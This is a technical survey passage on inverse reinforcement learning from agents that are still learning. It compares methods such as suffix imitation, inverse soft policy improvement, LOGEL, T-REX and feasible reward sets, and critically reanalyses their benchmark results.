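The minimum gap is also doubtful. If contexts vary continuously, some pairs of arms will be almost equally good, so no fixed gap separates the best arm from the rest. Kong and colleagues draw their contexts from a Gaussian distribution and then limit their length. With 50 features and 200 arms, the best arm should lead by less than 0.005 in roughly one context in ten. In a near tie, the learner's pick may be little better than random, so η is close to one half and 1/(1 − 2η) has no useful upper bound.

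The usual replacement is a *margin condition*, which allows near ties but requires them to be rare. For two arms whose expected rewards differ by τ(X) in context X, *Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2019) writes it as

P(0 < |τ(X)| ≤ h) ≤ γhᵃ for every h > 0

A larger exponent a means fewer near ties. A fixed gap is the extreme case, where a is infinite, and *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm for High-Dimensional Contextual Linear Bandit* (2021) describes it as the easiest case.

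With a = 1, the share of contexts with a gap below h is at most proportional to h. On the remaining contexts, LinUCB's regret is at most of order (ln N)²/h, and each mistake adds at least h to the regret, so LinUCB makes at most about (ln N)²/h² mistakes there. Adding the mistake rates for the two groups and choosing h to minimize the sum gives an upper bound of order N^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors. Making the log a thousand times longer lowers this bound about tenfold, compared with 32-fold for a bound of order 1/√N.

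Regret should fall faster than this, because choosing the wrong action loses almost no reward when the actions are nearly tied. The proof doesn't reflect this because its first step uses the same upper bound of 2 on the regret from every mistake.

### Direction without size

Kong and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the underlying utility function is "entirely recoverable" from the log. As in B-IRL, the length of θ̂ does not indicate the size of the rewards, and neither of the paper's two measures depends on that length.

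Recovering even the direction of θ∗ requires varied contexts. The simulated contexts point in all directions, so a vector that reproduces the choices has to be close to θ∗ in direction. A log of choices between only the sports and science articles couldn't determine that direction.

### When the early choices are worth keeping

Suffix imitation treats the choices a learner makes while it is still exploring as errors, whereas Guo et al. and Petriconi et al. use those choices to estimate the gaps between arms.

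If the learner's algorithm is known, an observer who wants the size of the gaps should use the early choices. The same applies when the arms never change, or when the log ends before the learner has settled, leaving no good suffix to imitate.

Suffix imitation should do better when the log is long, the contexts vary, the learning rule is unknown, and the observer only wants to choose good actions. The clearest case is a learner that explores at random and then commits, because its early choices would mislead any method that infers preferences from them.

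Suffix imitation is less clearly suited to a learner that never stops exploring. Thompson sampling with wide draws leaves noise in the suffix however late the observer cuts the log, so an observer who knows the width of the draws would probably do better to model the draws.

### Choosing T without seeing rewards

A cutoff of N^0.9 is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't depend on the learner's behaviour. An observer who knows λ can check it against the exploration widths √(xᵀΨ_t⁻¹x). With 50 features and λ = 1, the typical width in the simulations of Kong and colleagues should fall from 1 at the start to about 0.23 after 1,000 steps, 0.12 after 3,981 and 0.07 at the end. The observer can cut the log where the width levels off. The widths show how quickly exploration fades, but not whether it has become small compared with the gaps between arms.

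Held-out choices give a more direct test. The observer sets aside a random fifth of, say, the last 2,000 choices, fits θ̂ to the remaining choices after each candidate cut, and keeps the cut whose θ̂ best predicts the held-out choices. Removing choices does not disrupt the method, because suffix imitation treats each one as a separate example.

Choosing the length of the test period involves the same trade-off as choosing T. To set this length from the data, Han, Huang and Wang (2024) propose a method in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*. They compare models in pairs, adapt the window of recent data used in each comparison, and choose the winner by a knockout tournament.

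In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) give an algorithm that starts with the most recent example and repeatedly doubles the window backwards. At each size r, it compares the last r examples with the last 2r and stops when the two differ by more than four times a bound on the sampling error. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best window's guarantee, and the algorithm doesn't need to know how fast the data drift.

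The algorithm's use on a training log is limited because its proof requires independent examples and its high threshold can leave real changes undetected. Suppose a learner took sports in 90% of the last 1,000 choices and 80% of the last 2,000, which means it took sports in only 70% of the older 1,000. With a sampling limit of 1/√r, the threshold is 4/√1,000 = 0.126, so the algorithm would still accept the longer window. An observer could run the procedure on simulated learners with the same contexts to set a lower threshold.

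The observer should also fit θ̂ with several cuts, for example at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the log, and compare the directions of the estimates. If the direction keeps changing as the cut moves later, the learner was probably still changing too, and no suffix is safe to treat as expert behavior. None of these checks can detect a learner that settled on the wrong arms.

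## Inverse reinforcement learning from learners in sequential tasks

In a *sequential task*, such as walking or navigating a maze, each action affects what the learner faces next, whereas in a bandit problem a choice doesn't affect later contexts. The usual model is a Markov decision process. In state s the learner takes action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′, drawn from a distribution that depends on s and a. A reward k steps ahead is weighted by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. The learner's *policy* π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

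Suppose a robot stands at a fork. Turning left gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Turning right gives no reward but leads to a room, where the robot can press a button for a reward of 2 or wait and get no reward. Either action then ends the run. A robot that knows all this turns right. An observer who treated the fork as a bandit problem would wrongly conclude that turning right gives a larger immediate reward than turning left. The choice depends on each action's *Q-value*, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards the learner can expect afterwards.

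Choices also leave more about the rewards undetermined than in a bandit problem. Take any function g that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward with

r̄(s, a) = r(s, a) + g(s) − γ·E[g(s′)]

Along any path, the added terms cancel except for g at the starting state, so every policy's expected total reward changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. Adding these terms is called *shaping*. In a contextual bandit, it means adding the same amount to the reward of every available arm.

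Finally, a sequential learner can know exactly what is rewarding and still act badly because it hasn't yet worked out how to reach it. Such a learner can improve just by planning better, whereas a bandit learner improves by finding out about rewards. The methods below differ in which kind of improvement they model.

### Inverting a soft policy improvement

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, posed the problem of recovering a reward from a sequence of improving policies. Their method, *inverse soft policy improvement*, assumes that the learner values randomness as well as reward. Under its current policy π₁, its Q-values satisfy

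Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E_{s′} Σ_{a′} π₁(a′|s′)·[Q(s′, a′) − τ ln π₁(a′|s′)]

where the temperature τ sets how much it values randomness. The learner then switches to

π₂(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. An observer who knows both policies, τ, γ and the transition probabilities can work backwards:

1. Taking logarithms gives τ ln π₂(a|s) = Q(s, a) − τ ln Z(s). The observer knows the left side, and the unknown Z depends only on the state.
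2. Subtracting a number from all of a state's Q-values has the same effect as shaping the reward with g(s) = −τ ln Z(s). So τ ln π₂(a|s) is the Q-value of π₁ under a shaped reward r̄.
3. Putting it into the equation for Q and solving for r̄ gives

r̄(s, a) = τ ln π₂(a|s) + τγ·E_{s′} KL( π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′) )

The KL term measures how much the learner changed its behaviour in the states that the action leads to. The table applies the formula to the robot at the fork, with τ = γ = 1 and a first policy that chooses at random.

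| Action | π₁ | π₂ | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 | −1.10 |
| Turn right | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Press the button | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2 | −0.13 |
| Wait | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 | −2.13 |

The recovered rewards rank turning right above turning left, although its true reward is lower. But the recovered totals for the three possible runs are correct up to a constant. They are −1.10, −0.10 and −2.10, each 2.10 below the true totals of 1, 2 and 0. The recovered reward is therefore safe for planning in the same building but could mislead in one where turning right leads somewhere else. If the true reward depends only on the state, Jacq and colleagues can separate it from the shaping and recover it up to a constant, at least when the transitions are deterministic.

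In a contextual bandit, the next context doesn't depend on the arm, so the KL term is the same for every arm. The formula then reduces to τ ln π₂ plus a constant, and the first policy drops out. This is the Boltzmann-rational model, which assumes that the learner already knew the true rewards when it formed its second policy. The method is a poor match for a bandit learner because it assumes that the learner evaluates its current policy perfectly before improving it, while a bandit learner's main difficulty is that it doesn't know the rewards.

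In practice the observer sees only *trajectories*, recorded runs of states and actions. Jacq and colleagues first estimate each policy by maximum likelihood, then fit a single reward to all the improvements, with a separate shaping function for each improvement. They tested this on a small grid world with 1,000 state–action pairs per update. The observer assumed τ = 0.7, although the true value was 0.3. It then trained on the recovered reward. The table gives the observer's score under the true reward, for which the best possible score was 5.68.

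| Learner | Improvements observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random improvements | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The method worked even for learners that broke its assumption, though the observer did slightly worse than the Q-learner.

Jacq and colleagues also tested their method on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with a learner that used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the observer scored 1.54 on Reacher (an arm), 1.40 on HalfCheetah, 1.53 on Ant and −0.99 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. They suspect that the method failed on Hopper because the robot often fell early in training and the observer inferred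 that lying on the ground was rewarding.

A score above 1 is easier to reach than it sounds, because the learner was still improving when observation stopped, and the observer started from a copy of the learner's last policy and made 30 further updates of its own. The figures for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning came from other papers, whose demonstrators were close to optimal, so no baseline used the same data.

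### Learners that follow the reward gradient

A real learner's performance sometimes drops before it improves. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, therefore assume only that the learner moves its policy in the direction that would raise its expected reward fastest. This assumption allows for drops, because too long a step in that direction can lower performance.

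Let p_t be the learner's policy parameters at step t, and let the reward be linear in known features with weights θ∗. The matrix J_t records how fast the expected discounted total of each feature changes with each policy parameter. With a learning rate η_t, the update is

p_{t+1} = p_t + η_t J_t θ∗

An observer who knows everything here except θ∗ has an ordinary regression problem. The least-squares solution is

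θ̂ = (Σ η_t² J_tᵀJ_t)⁻¹ Σ η_t J_tᵀ(p_{t+1} − p_t)

provided that the matrix has an inverse.

Consider a delivery robot that earns 1 for each parcel and loses 2 for each collision, so θ∗ = (1, −2). Its policy has one parameter, its speed, and its learning rate is 0.1. At first, raising the speed by one unit would add parcels at a rate of 3 and collisions at a rate of 1. The reward gradient is 3 − 2 = 1, and the robot raises its speed by 0.10. Later the rates are 2.5 and 1.1, the gradient is 0.3, and the robot raises its speed by 0.03. Dividing each change by 0.1 gives the observer two equations:

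3θ₁ + θ₂ = 1

2.5θ₁ + 1.1θ₂ = 0.3

The only solution is (1, −2). One step alone would have left a line of possible weights. The end of training would be less informative, because a converged learner no longer moves. If the rates at that point were 2 and 1, the observer would learn only that 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 0, which fixes the ratio of the weights but not their scale, so both could be zero. Here the learning history also determines the scale, which an expert's behaviour does not reveal.

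The solution is sensitive to errors in J_t, which the observer must estimate from trajectories. If the observer estimated the last collision rate as 1.0 instead of 1.1, the solution would be (1.4, −3.2). Ramponi and colleagues prove an error bound with a component that shrinks only with more trajectories per policy, not with more learning steps. This component did not seem to matter in their experiments, possibly in part because they normalised the weights before comparing them, which hides any error in the weight vector's length.

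The full algorithm, LOGEL, doesn't need the policy parameters or the learning rates. It estimates each policy by behaviour cloning, then alternates between fitting the rates and fitting the weights. It can't recover the scale of the weights, because doubling every rate and halving the weights predicts the same steps. It also loses most of the information in the delivery example, because if each step can have its own learning rate, only the sign of a change in speed constrains the weights. LOGEL therefore relies on policies with many parameters, where the direction of each step still constrains the ratios between weights.

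Ramponi and colleagues tested LOGEL on a grid world with five regions, with reward weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. LOGEL recovered the weights for all four types of learner, including Q-learning and two soft methods that don't follow the gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed for the gradient learner and needed more learning steps than LOGEL for two of the others. On Hopper, LOGEL found a useful reward, while Jacq and colleagues' method failed again. On Reacher, the reward LOGEL found made the observer learn more slowly.

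The robot comparison wasn't equal, because LOGEL used a linear reward with hand-chosen features, while the older method had to learn its reward with a neural network. On Hopper, the features were just the distance moved and the squared size of the action. LOGEL's success there may be due more to these two features than to the gradient assumption.

A real learner follows a noisy estimate of the gradient, but LOGEL, like IBCB, replaces what the learner experienced with its expected value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats the noise as part of the problem. Several agents run stochastic gradient algorithms from random starting points. An observer sees only their successive estimates and tries to reconstruct the whole reward function in real time, without being able to choose where the agents evaluate their gradients.

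### Ranking later behaviour above earlier

An observer can also drop the update rule and assume only that later behaviour is better. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced, learns a reward from ranked trajectories. If R(τ) is the total recovered reward along trajectory τ, the loss for a pair is

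−ln[ exp R(τ_better) / (exp R(τ_worse) + exp R(τ_better)) ]

The loss is 0.69 when the two totals are equal, 0.13 when the better trajectory's total is 2 higher, and 2.13 when it is 2 lower. A neural network computes the reward at each state, and training adjusts it to lower the loss over many pairs of short clips. T-REX doesn't need the demonstrator's actions or the transition probabilities. Because it learns from the ranking what makes some behaviour better, the recovered reward can favour behaviour better than any in the data. As in B-IRL, the length of the estimate is a poor guide to the size of the rewards.

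Most of the experiments ranked demonstrations by true score. With 12 trajectories from successive checkpoints of a PPO learner, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. It scored 221 on Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but 0 on Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. These results are from the best of three training runs.

For three simulated robots, Brown and colleagues also replaced the true ranking with the order in which PPO had produced the trajectories. The table shows the distance travelled, and higher stages have better demonstrations. GAIL is an imitation method that trains a policy to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the demonstrations.

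| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.4 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 8.4 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 26.3 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
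| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 5.8 |

Time order worked about as well as the true ranking on HalfCheetah and beat the best demonstration everywhere except at Ant's second stage. GAIL was ahead at Hopper's third stage in Brown and colleagues' figures, although their text says time order beat GAIL everywhere except at Ant's second stage. The test still required true returns to choose each stage's demonstrations, which were the worst 9 to 40 of about 100 trajectories.

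In a separate test on Hopper, T-REX tolerated up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. The more serious problem is that a correct order shows what changed during learning, which may not be what the reward depends on. In Pong, better players keep the ball in play for longer, and T-REX learned to prefer long games that nobody clearly won. Conversely, if a learner avoided collisions from the first day, early and late trajectories contain equally few, so the ranking gives no evidence that collisions are bad.

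### What improvement alone can reveal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study how much an observer can learn from a learner, assuming only that the learner's average regret goes to zero. If the full set of reward functions is allowed, the observer can learn nothing useful in the worst case. For example, a learner that takes the same action at every step has no regret if that action has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, but it also has no regret if all the actions have the same reward. The observer's estimate can't be close to both reward functions, so its cumulative error grows in proportion to time for at least one of them.

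Finding a good action is much easier. In a task with one state, if the observer always predicts that the learner's last action is the best, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's regret. This strategy is suffix imitation with a suffix of one choice.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend this bound to tasks with several states by replacing the added 1 with the number of states, but the extension fails under their own definition of loss. Suppose the first action is a permanent choice between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to a reward of 0. A learner that takes the good door has no regret. The observer must predict the first action before seeing anything, and its loss counts the whole run that its own predictions would produce. If it picks the wrong door, it loses 1 at every step, so its total loss can exceed the stated bound of 3.

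They get a stronger result for a learner that chooses Boltzmann-rationally from reward estimates that converge to the true values. The observer computes each action's share of all past choices and inverts the Boltzmann formula, which amounts to fitting pooled B-IRL. For example, if two actions have shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and β = 5, the estimated reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3)/5 = 0.17. If the learner's cumulative error grows like √T, so does the observer's, up to a logarithmic factor. The early choices still bias the estimate, as they did in the sports-and-science log, but the bias shrinks as the log grows.

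The guarantee is weaker for actions the learner rarely takes. The bound includes a factor of 1/κ, where κ is the smallest probability of any action, so if that probability is 0.001, the bound is multiplied by 1,000. In sequential tasks, the method recovers Q-values, but only after the observer specifies their average in each state. An error in that average is equivalent to shaping the reward.

### Goals that change

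A person who stops looking for food after lunch does so because food is now less rewarding, not because they have learned anything about it. Several methods model actual changes in reward like this, and their results can closely resemble those of a method for learners.

In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, wrote the reward as a sum of a few fixed *goal maps*, each with a weight that changes over time:

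r_t(s) = Σ_k α_{k,t} u_k(s)

The map u_k gives the reward at every location, and each weight α_{k,t} follows a random walk, much as the learner's beliefs do in NB-ICB. Fitting alternates between estimating the maps and estimating the weights.

They applied this to mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and endpoints. For thirsty mice, two reward maps were enough: one rewarded the water port and the other the way home. The reward for water was high when a mouse entered, and the reward for home exceeded it after about six seconds. For mice with free access to water, the method found a home map and an "explore" map that rewarded many places inside the maze. It predicted held-out trips much better than two methods with fixed rewards. Neither of those methods could represent change over time, so the comparison doesn't show that changing goals predict behavior better than, for example, a policy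 that varies with the time since entry.

Ashwood and colleagues were not studying learning, and their clustering of similar trips also removed roughly the first 25 trips of each animal. Their time index restarts with every trip, so the weights describe what happens within a trip and average over anything the mice learned during the night.

Applying the same model to the whole night would be risky. The model has no separate temperature, so larger weights mean more consistent choices. If a mouse was equally thirsty all night but gradually learned the route, its choices would become more consistent, and the fitted weights would wrongly show a growing desire for water. Dynamic IRL also computes the mouse's plan at each second as if the current reward would last forever, so it can't represent a mouse that heads home because it expects to be tired soon.

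Other methods let rewards switch abruptly instead of changing gradually. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models the animal as switching between discrete intentions according to a Markov chain. SWIRL (2025) combines switching rewards with dependence on the animal's history, so it could represent a mouse that values the water port less because it has just drunk. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) cites both SWIRL and dynamic IRL. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) instead recovers time-varying reward weights from recurring patterns of behaviour. It covers both mazes and freely moving mice, but it checks the recovered rewards only in discrete settings, where the calculation is tractable.

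None of these models includes the outcomes the animal experienced, so we can't tell from a good fit whether the animal's goal or its knowledge changed. A weight that resets at the start of every trip more likely reflects thirst, while one that carries over from trip to trip more likely reflects learning. An experimenter could also test this by moving the water port, because a mouse that still wants water but doesn't know the new location should go to the old one first.

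### Rewards consistent with every imperfect demonstrator

Kim and colleagues (2026) need only an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. They assume nothing about how demonstrators improve or make mistakes. The observer rules out every reward under which a demonstrator's shortfall would exceed its limit, and Kim and colleagues call the remaining rewards the *feasible reward set*. To fix the scale, they require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state–action pairs. All the conditions are linear, so a standard solver can search the set.

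They argue that pooling the data and fitting maximum-entropy IRL, the sequential version of the Boltzmann model, can infer a badly wrong reward. For example, suppose a traveller is equally likely to be at any of three junctions, each with a shortcut and a detour. The true reward is 1/3 for each shortcut and 0 for each detour. Each of three demonstrators knows a different shortcut and takes the detour at the other two junctions. Two-thirds of the pooled choices at each junction are then detours, so the maximum-entropy fit assigns the detour a higher reward than the shortcut at every junction.

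The best policy earns 1/3 per step and each demonstrator earns 1/9, so the correct limit is ε = 2/9. Kim and colleagues select the reward from the feasible set that maximises how much more the demonstrators earn, on average, than a poor baseline policy. If the baseline always takes the detour, the selected reward is all on the shortcuts. The first demonstrator's limit then implies that the second and third shortcuts are worth at most 2/3 together, so the first is worth at least 1/3. The same argument applies to the other two shortcuts, so the only solution is the true reward.

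The inferred reward in this example also depends heavily on the baseline. A reward of 1/3 for each detour satisfies all the limits too, since each demonstrator would then fall short by only 1/9. Kim and colleagues suggest using a uniformly random policy when there is no natural baseline. Here, a random traveller takes more shortcuts than the demonstrators do, so the selection rule would put all the reward on the detours, the same mistake as the pooled fit. The limits also matter, since with ε = 1/3 the observer could put the entire reward on one shortcut.

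Their theorem against the baselines concerns different data. They prove that on some datasets, the error of maximum-entropy and ranking estimators like T-REX stays above a fixed constant, even though some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal and has a small declared limit. On those datasets, the feasible set is almost exactly right. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the older methods usually fail. Ranking also needs one demonstrator to be better than another, and in the example all three are equally good.

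In the main experiment, travellers crossed a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden portals, and each demonstrator knew one portal. With the feasible-set method, going from one demonstrator to 20 cut the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator instead knew one more portal than the last, maximum entropy improved from 0.594 to 0.330, but the feasible-set method reached 0.002.

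In a second test, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was fine-tuned to judge chains of calls to five arithmetic tools. Each demonstrator knew one tool. The feasible-set method preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy and the 50% that a constant reward would score.

An observer could apply this to a training log by treating each batch as a separate demonstrator and giving later batches smaller limits. The observer wouldn't need to model exploration, because a batch with many exploratory choices would have a looser limit. Early batches also couldn't outweigh late ones, the way they do in a pooled fit. But without the rewards, the observer can't measure how far a batch fell short, so the limits have to come from another source. A known regret bound for the learner's algorithm could supply them, though such bounds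 are usually loose. Without such a bound, Kim and colleagues recommend tuning the limits, starting with mild values and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data.

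## How the methods compare with the baselines in experiments

Nearly all the comparative evidence comes from two benchmarks, each built by the same group that built the method that performed best on it. Hüyük and colleagues tested B-ICB and NB-ICB on simulated liver allocation, and Xu and colleagues tested IBCB on synthetic data and film ratings.

### Simulated liver allocation

The liver benchmark combines real patients with simulated decision-makers. Hüyük and colleagues drew 500 organ arrivals at random from the American transplant records, with two patients for each. In their study of real allocations, the actual recipient was a third option, and that may be true here too. They set θ∗ by regressing transplant recipients' survival times on the patients' features. Seven simulated agents then allocated the organs, in five runs each.

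The stationary agent has θ∗ from the start. Three agents learn from rewards: a Thompson sampler, an optimistic agent with an exploration bonus, and a greedy agent that never explores on purpose. The other three are the artificial learners described earlier. The stepping agent switches suddenly to θ∗, the linear agent approaches it steadily, and the regressing agent moves to it and then back.

The table gives the reward error. The uniform guess scores 0.477 for every agent.

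| Agent | B-ICB | B-IRL | Inverse soft policy improvement | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | **0.121** | 0.252 | 0.231 | 1.482 |
| Thompson sampling | **0.149** | 0.224 | 0.206 | 1.463 |
| Optimistic | **0.148** | 0.258 | 0.276 | 1.480 |
| Greedy | **0.141** | 0.266 | 0.263 | 1.479 |
| Stepping | **0.161** | 0.237 | 0.237 | 1.447 |
| Linear | **0.225** | 0.266 | 0.266 | 1.428 |
| Regressing | **0.246** | 0.251 | 0.250 | 1.438 |

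B-ICB has the lowest error in every row, but its lead for the regressing agent is only 0.004. A method that recovered only an artificial agent's average weights would have an error of 0.239 (half of 0.477), and B-IRL's errors for the artificial agents are all close to that. B-ICB does better than this for the stepping agent, but not for the regressing agent. It infers θ∗ from how beliefs change, and the regressing agent's beliefs end where they began.

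Inverse soft policy improvement adds little as a second baseline. In a bandit problem, it amounts to assuming that the agent chooses more consistently over time, and its errors are within about 0.02 of B-IRL's throughout.

The optimistic agent's bonus is the variance xᵀΣ_t x, whereas LinUCB uses a multiple of the standard deviation. Where the standard deviation is 0.1, this agent's bonus is only 0.01. Every method's reward error on this agent is within 0.013 of its error on the greedy agent, so the two agents probably made almost the same choices. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence of B-ICB's accuracy on the log of a learner with a substantial exploration bonus.

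### Why T-REX did worse than a guess

T-REX's error is about three times that of the uniform guess. Hüyük and colleagues had no rankings to give it, so they assumed that each later choice earned more than each earlier one. This is often reasonable in a maze or a video game, where a better policy leads to better situations. But in a bandit problem the contexts arrive at random, regardless of the policy. They point out that if sicker patients happen to arrive later, outcomes may get worse while the policy gets better.

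If learning raises the average reward of a choice by 0.05, and rewards vary between arrivals with a standard deviation of 0.3, a later choice earns a higher reward than an earlier one only 55% of the time, so 45% of the rankings are wrong. T-REX tolerated about 15% wrong rankings in the robot test of the previous section. The fit will mostly reflect whichever patient features happened to drift over the log.

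Two changes might have helped T-REX. Comparing blocks of 100 choices would cut the share of wrong rankings in this example to 12%, although a log of 500 choices has only five such blocks. The observer could also subtract the average features of the patients on offer from those of the chosen patient, which removes much of the variation between arrivals. Some of the error may also be in the length of the weight vector, since T-REX's loss does not tie its weights to the units of θ∗, so it would have been fairer to measure only the error in direction.

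### A suspicious result for the stationary agent

On the stationary agent, B-IRL's error is twice B-ICB's, even though B-IRL's assumption of fixed reward parameters is exactly true there.

The same experiment suggests that something went wrong with B-IRL's result on the full log. Hüyük and colleagues also fitted B-IRL separately to each tenth and each fifth of this agent's log, and the average errors were 0.424 with 50 choices and 0.294 with 100. These errors shrink with the square root of the number of choices, as expected. At that rate, the error with all 500 choices should be 0.13, which is close to B-ICB's 0.121 and about half of B-IRL's actual error.

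The reported uncertainty also suggests that one or two bad runs probably account for most of the gap, perhaps because the sampler had not converged. The paper gives B-IRL's error as 0.252 with a standard error of 0.24 over five runs. Since errors can't be negative, one run must have had an error of about 1.2 while the other four averaged about 0.01, which is implausibly good. If the 0.24 is instead a standard deviation, one run at 0.7 and four at about 0.15 would produce it.

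B-IRL's standard errors are also large for the three agents that learn from rewards, at 0.11 to 0.18. For the Thompson sampler, the gap of 0.075 between B-IRL and B-ICB is smaller than B-IRL's standard error alone. The clearest advantage in the table is for the stepping agent, where the gap is 0.076 and the standard errors are 0.03 and 0.02. Medians, or the differences within each run, would show how much of the advantage for the other agents is real.

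The square-root rule also gives a rough estimate of B-IRL's error when fitted only to late data, a baseline that Hüyük and colleagues didn't report separately. The stepping agent uses θ∗ throughout the second half of its log, so a fit to those 250 choices should have an error of about 0.19. That would close about two-thirds of the gap between the pooled fit and B-ICB. For the linear agent, a similar calculation gives roughly 0.22, about the same as B-ICB's error. Fitting only late data would not help with the regressing agent, whose later weights are no closer to θ∗ than its earlier ones.

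### Beliefs, predictions and misspecified rewards

The next table gives the belief error, which compares the recovered and actual estimates at every step. In the three right-hand columns, the agents' rewards depended on the squares of age, INR and weight difference, but every method still used the plain features.

| Agent | B-IRL | B-ICB | NB-ICB | B-IRL, squared features | B-ICB, squared features | NB-ICB, squared features |
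|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.252 | **0.120** | 0.201 | **0.125** | 0.188 | 0.278 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.206 | **0.140** | 0.178 | 0.213 | **0.164** | 0.233 |
| Stepping | 0.262 | 0.234 | **0.150** | 0.222 | 0.189 | **0.140** |
| Linear | 0.165 | 0.153 | **0.134** | 0.398 | 0.378 | **0.204** |
| Regressing | 0.154 | 0.147 | **0.140** | 0.244 | 0.215 | **0.179** |

When the rewards are linear, B-ICB performs best for agents that update by Bayes' rule and NB-ICB performs best for the artificial schedules, as expected from their assumptions. The margins over B-IRL are small for the linear and regressing agents. NB-ICB succeeds most clearly on the sudden switch, although it assumes gradual change.

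With the squared features, B-IRL beats both new methods on the stationary agent, though B-ICB's standard error there is 0.11, so its ranking is uncertain. B-IRL's error was also lower with the wrong features than with the right ones, which is another reason to distrust the 0.252, although θ∗ differed between the tests.

The linear agent is a harder case. B-IRL and B-ICB both do worse than the uniform guess, which has an error of 0.332, and change-point IRL with five intervals does better than both, with an error of 0.291. These errors are harder to interpret than the others because they compare a weight on age with a weight on age squared, so even the best linear approximation to the agent's rewards may have a nonzero error.

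B-ICB recovers the weights more accurately than B-IRL, but the two methods predict the Thompson sampler's choices about equally well. The KL distance between the recovered and actual choice probabilities is 0.024 for B-ICB and 0.025 for B-IRL, compared with 0.549 for the uniform guess. B-ICB predicts the greedy agent better, with a distance of 0.011 against 0.022 for B-IRL. The simpler B-IRL could therefore be enough for forecasting a Thompson sampler's allocations, but an auditor of its priorities would have more reason to prefer B-ICB.

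Hüyük and colleagues also tested sudden policy changes, using the simulated clinicians who switched from using waiting time to using a severity score and back. The belief error was 1.158 for a single B-IRL fit, 0.422 for ten equal intervals, 0.310 for change-point IRL with five intervals and 0.308 for NB-ICB. Hüyük and colleagues describe NB-ICB as more accurate than the change-point method, but the difference of 0.002 is too small to support this, given uncertainties of 0.024 and 0.032. They didn't run B-ICB on this log.

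### The batched benchmark on synthetic data

Xu and colleagues used much longer logs, with 20 batches of 1,000 choices, and averaged the scores over five runs. The table shows scores for a LinUCB learner that receives rewards without noise. The first row contains the learner's own scores (the oracle limit).

| Method | OL-Fitness | BT-Fitness | Average reward | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
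| Learner | 0.883 | 1 | 0.641 | – |
| IBCB | 0.882 | 0.856 | 0.598 | 6.6 |
| B-IRL | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.588 | 37.0 |
| B-ICB, 1% of the log | 0.805 | 0.800 | 0.581 | 86.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | – | 0.791 | 0.577 | 116.9 |

IBCB nearly matches the learner on OL-Fitness. Its advantage over B-IRL is much smaller in the quality of new choices, where it earns 0.010 more per step. The learner earns 0.053 more than B-IRL, so IBCB closes about a fifth of the gap. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the rewards lowers OL-Fitness to 0.865 for IBCB and 0.802 for B-IRL.

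The average rewards, like the BT-Fitness scores, don't quite match the description of the data. Under the stated settings, always picking the first arm should earn about 0.73 per step, well above the learner's 0.641, so the absolute levels are hard to interpret.

With a Thompson sampling learner, IBCB's OL-Fitness was far below the learner's. Its scores appear to include 0.567 and 0.613, depending on the reward noise, while the learner scored 0.857 to 0.876. The baselines scored lower than IBCB, mostly between 0.42 and 0.48. IBCB still agreed with this learner's final policy on 86–88% of new choices, slightly more often than with the LinUCB learner's.

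The likely reason is the length of the recovered vector. This length affects OL-Fitness but not BT-Fitness, and for Thompson sampling it depends on an arbitrary constant.

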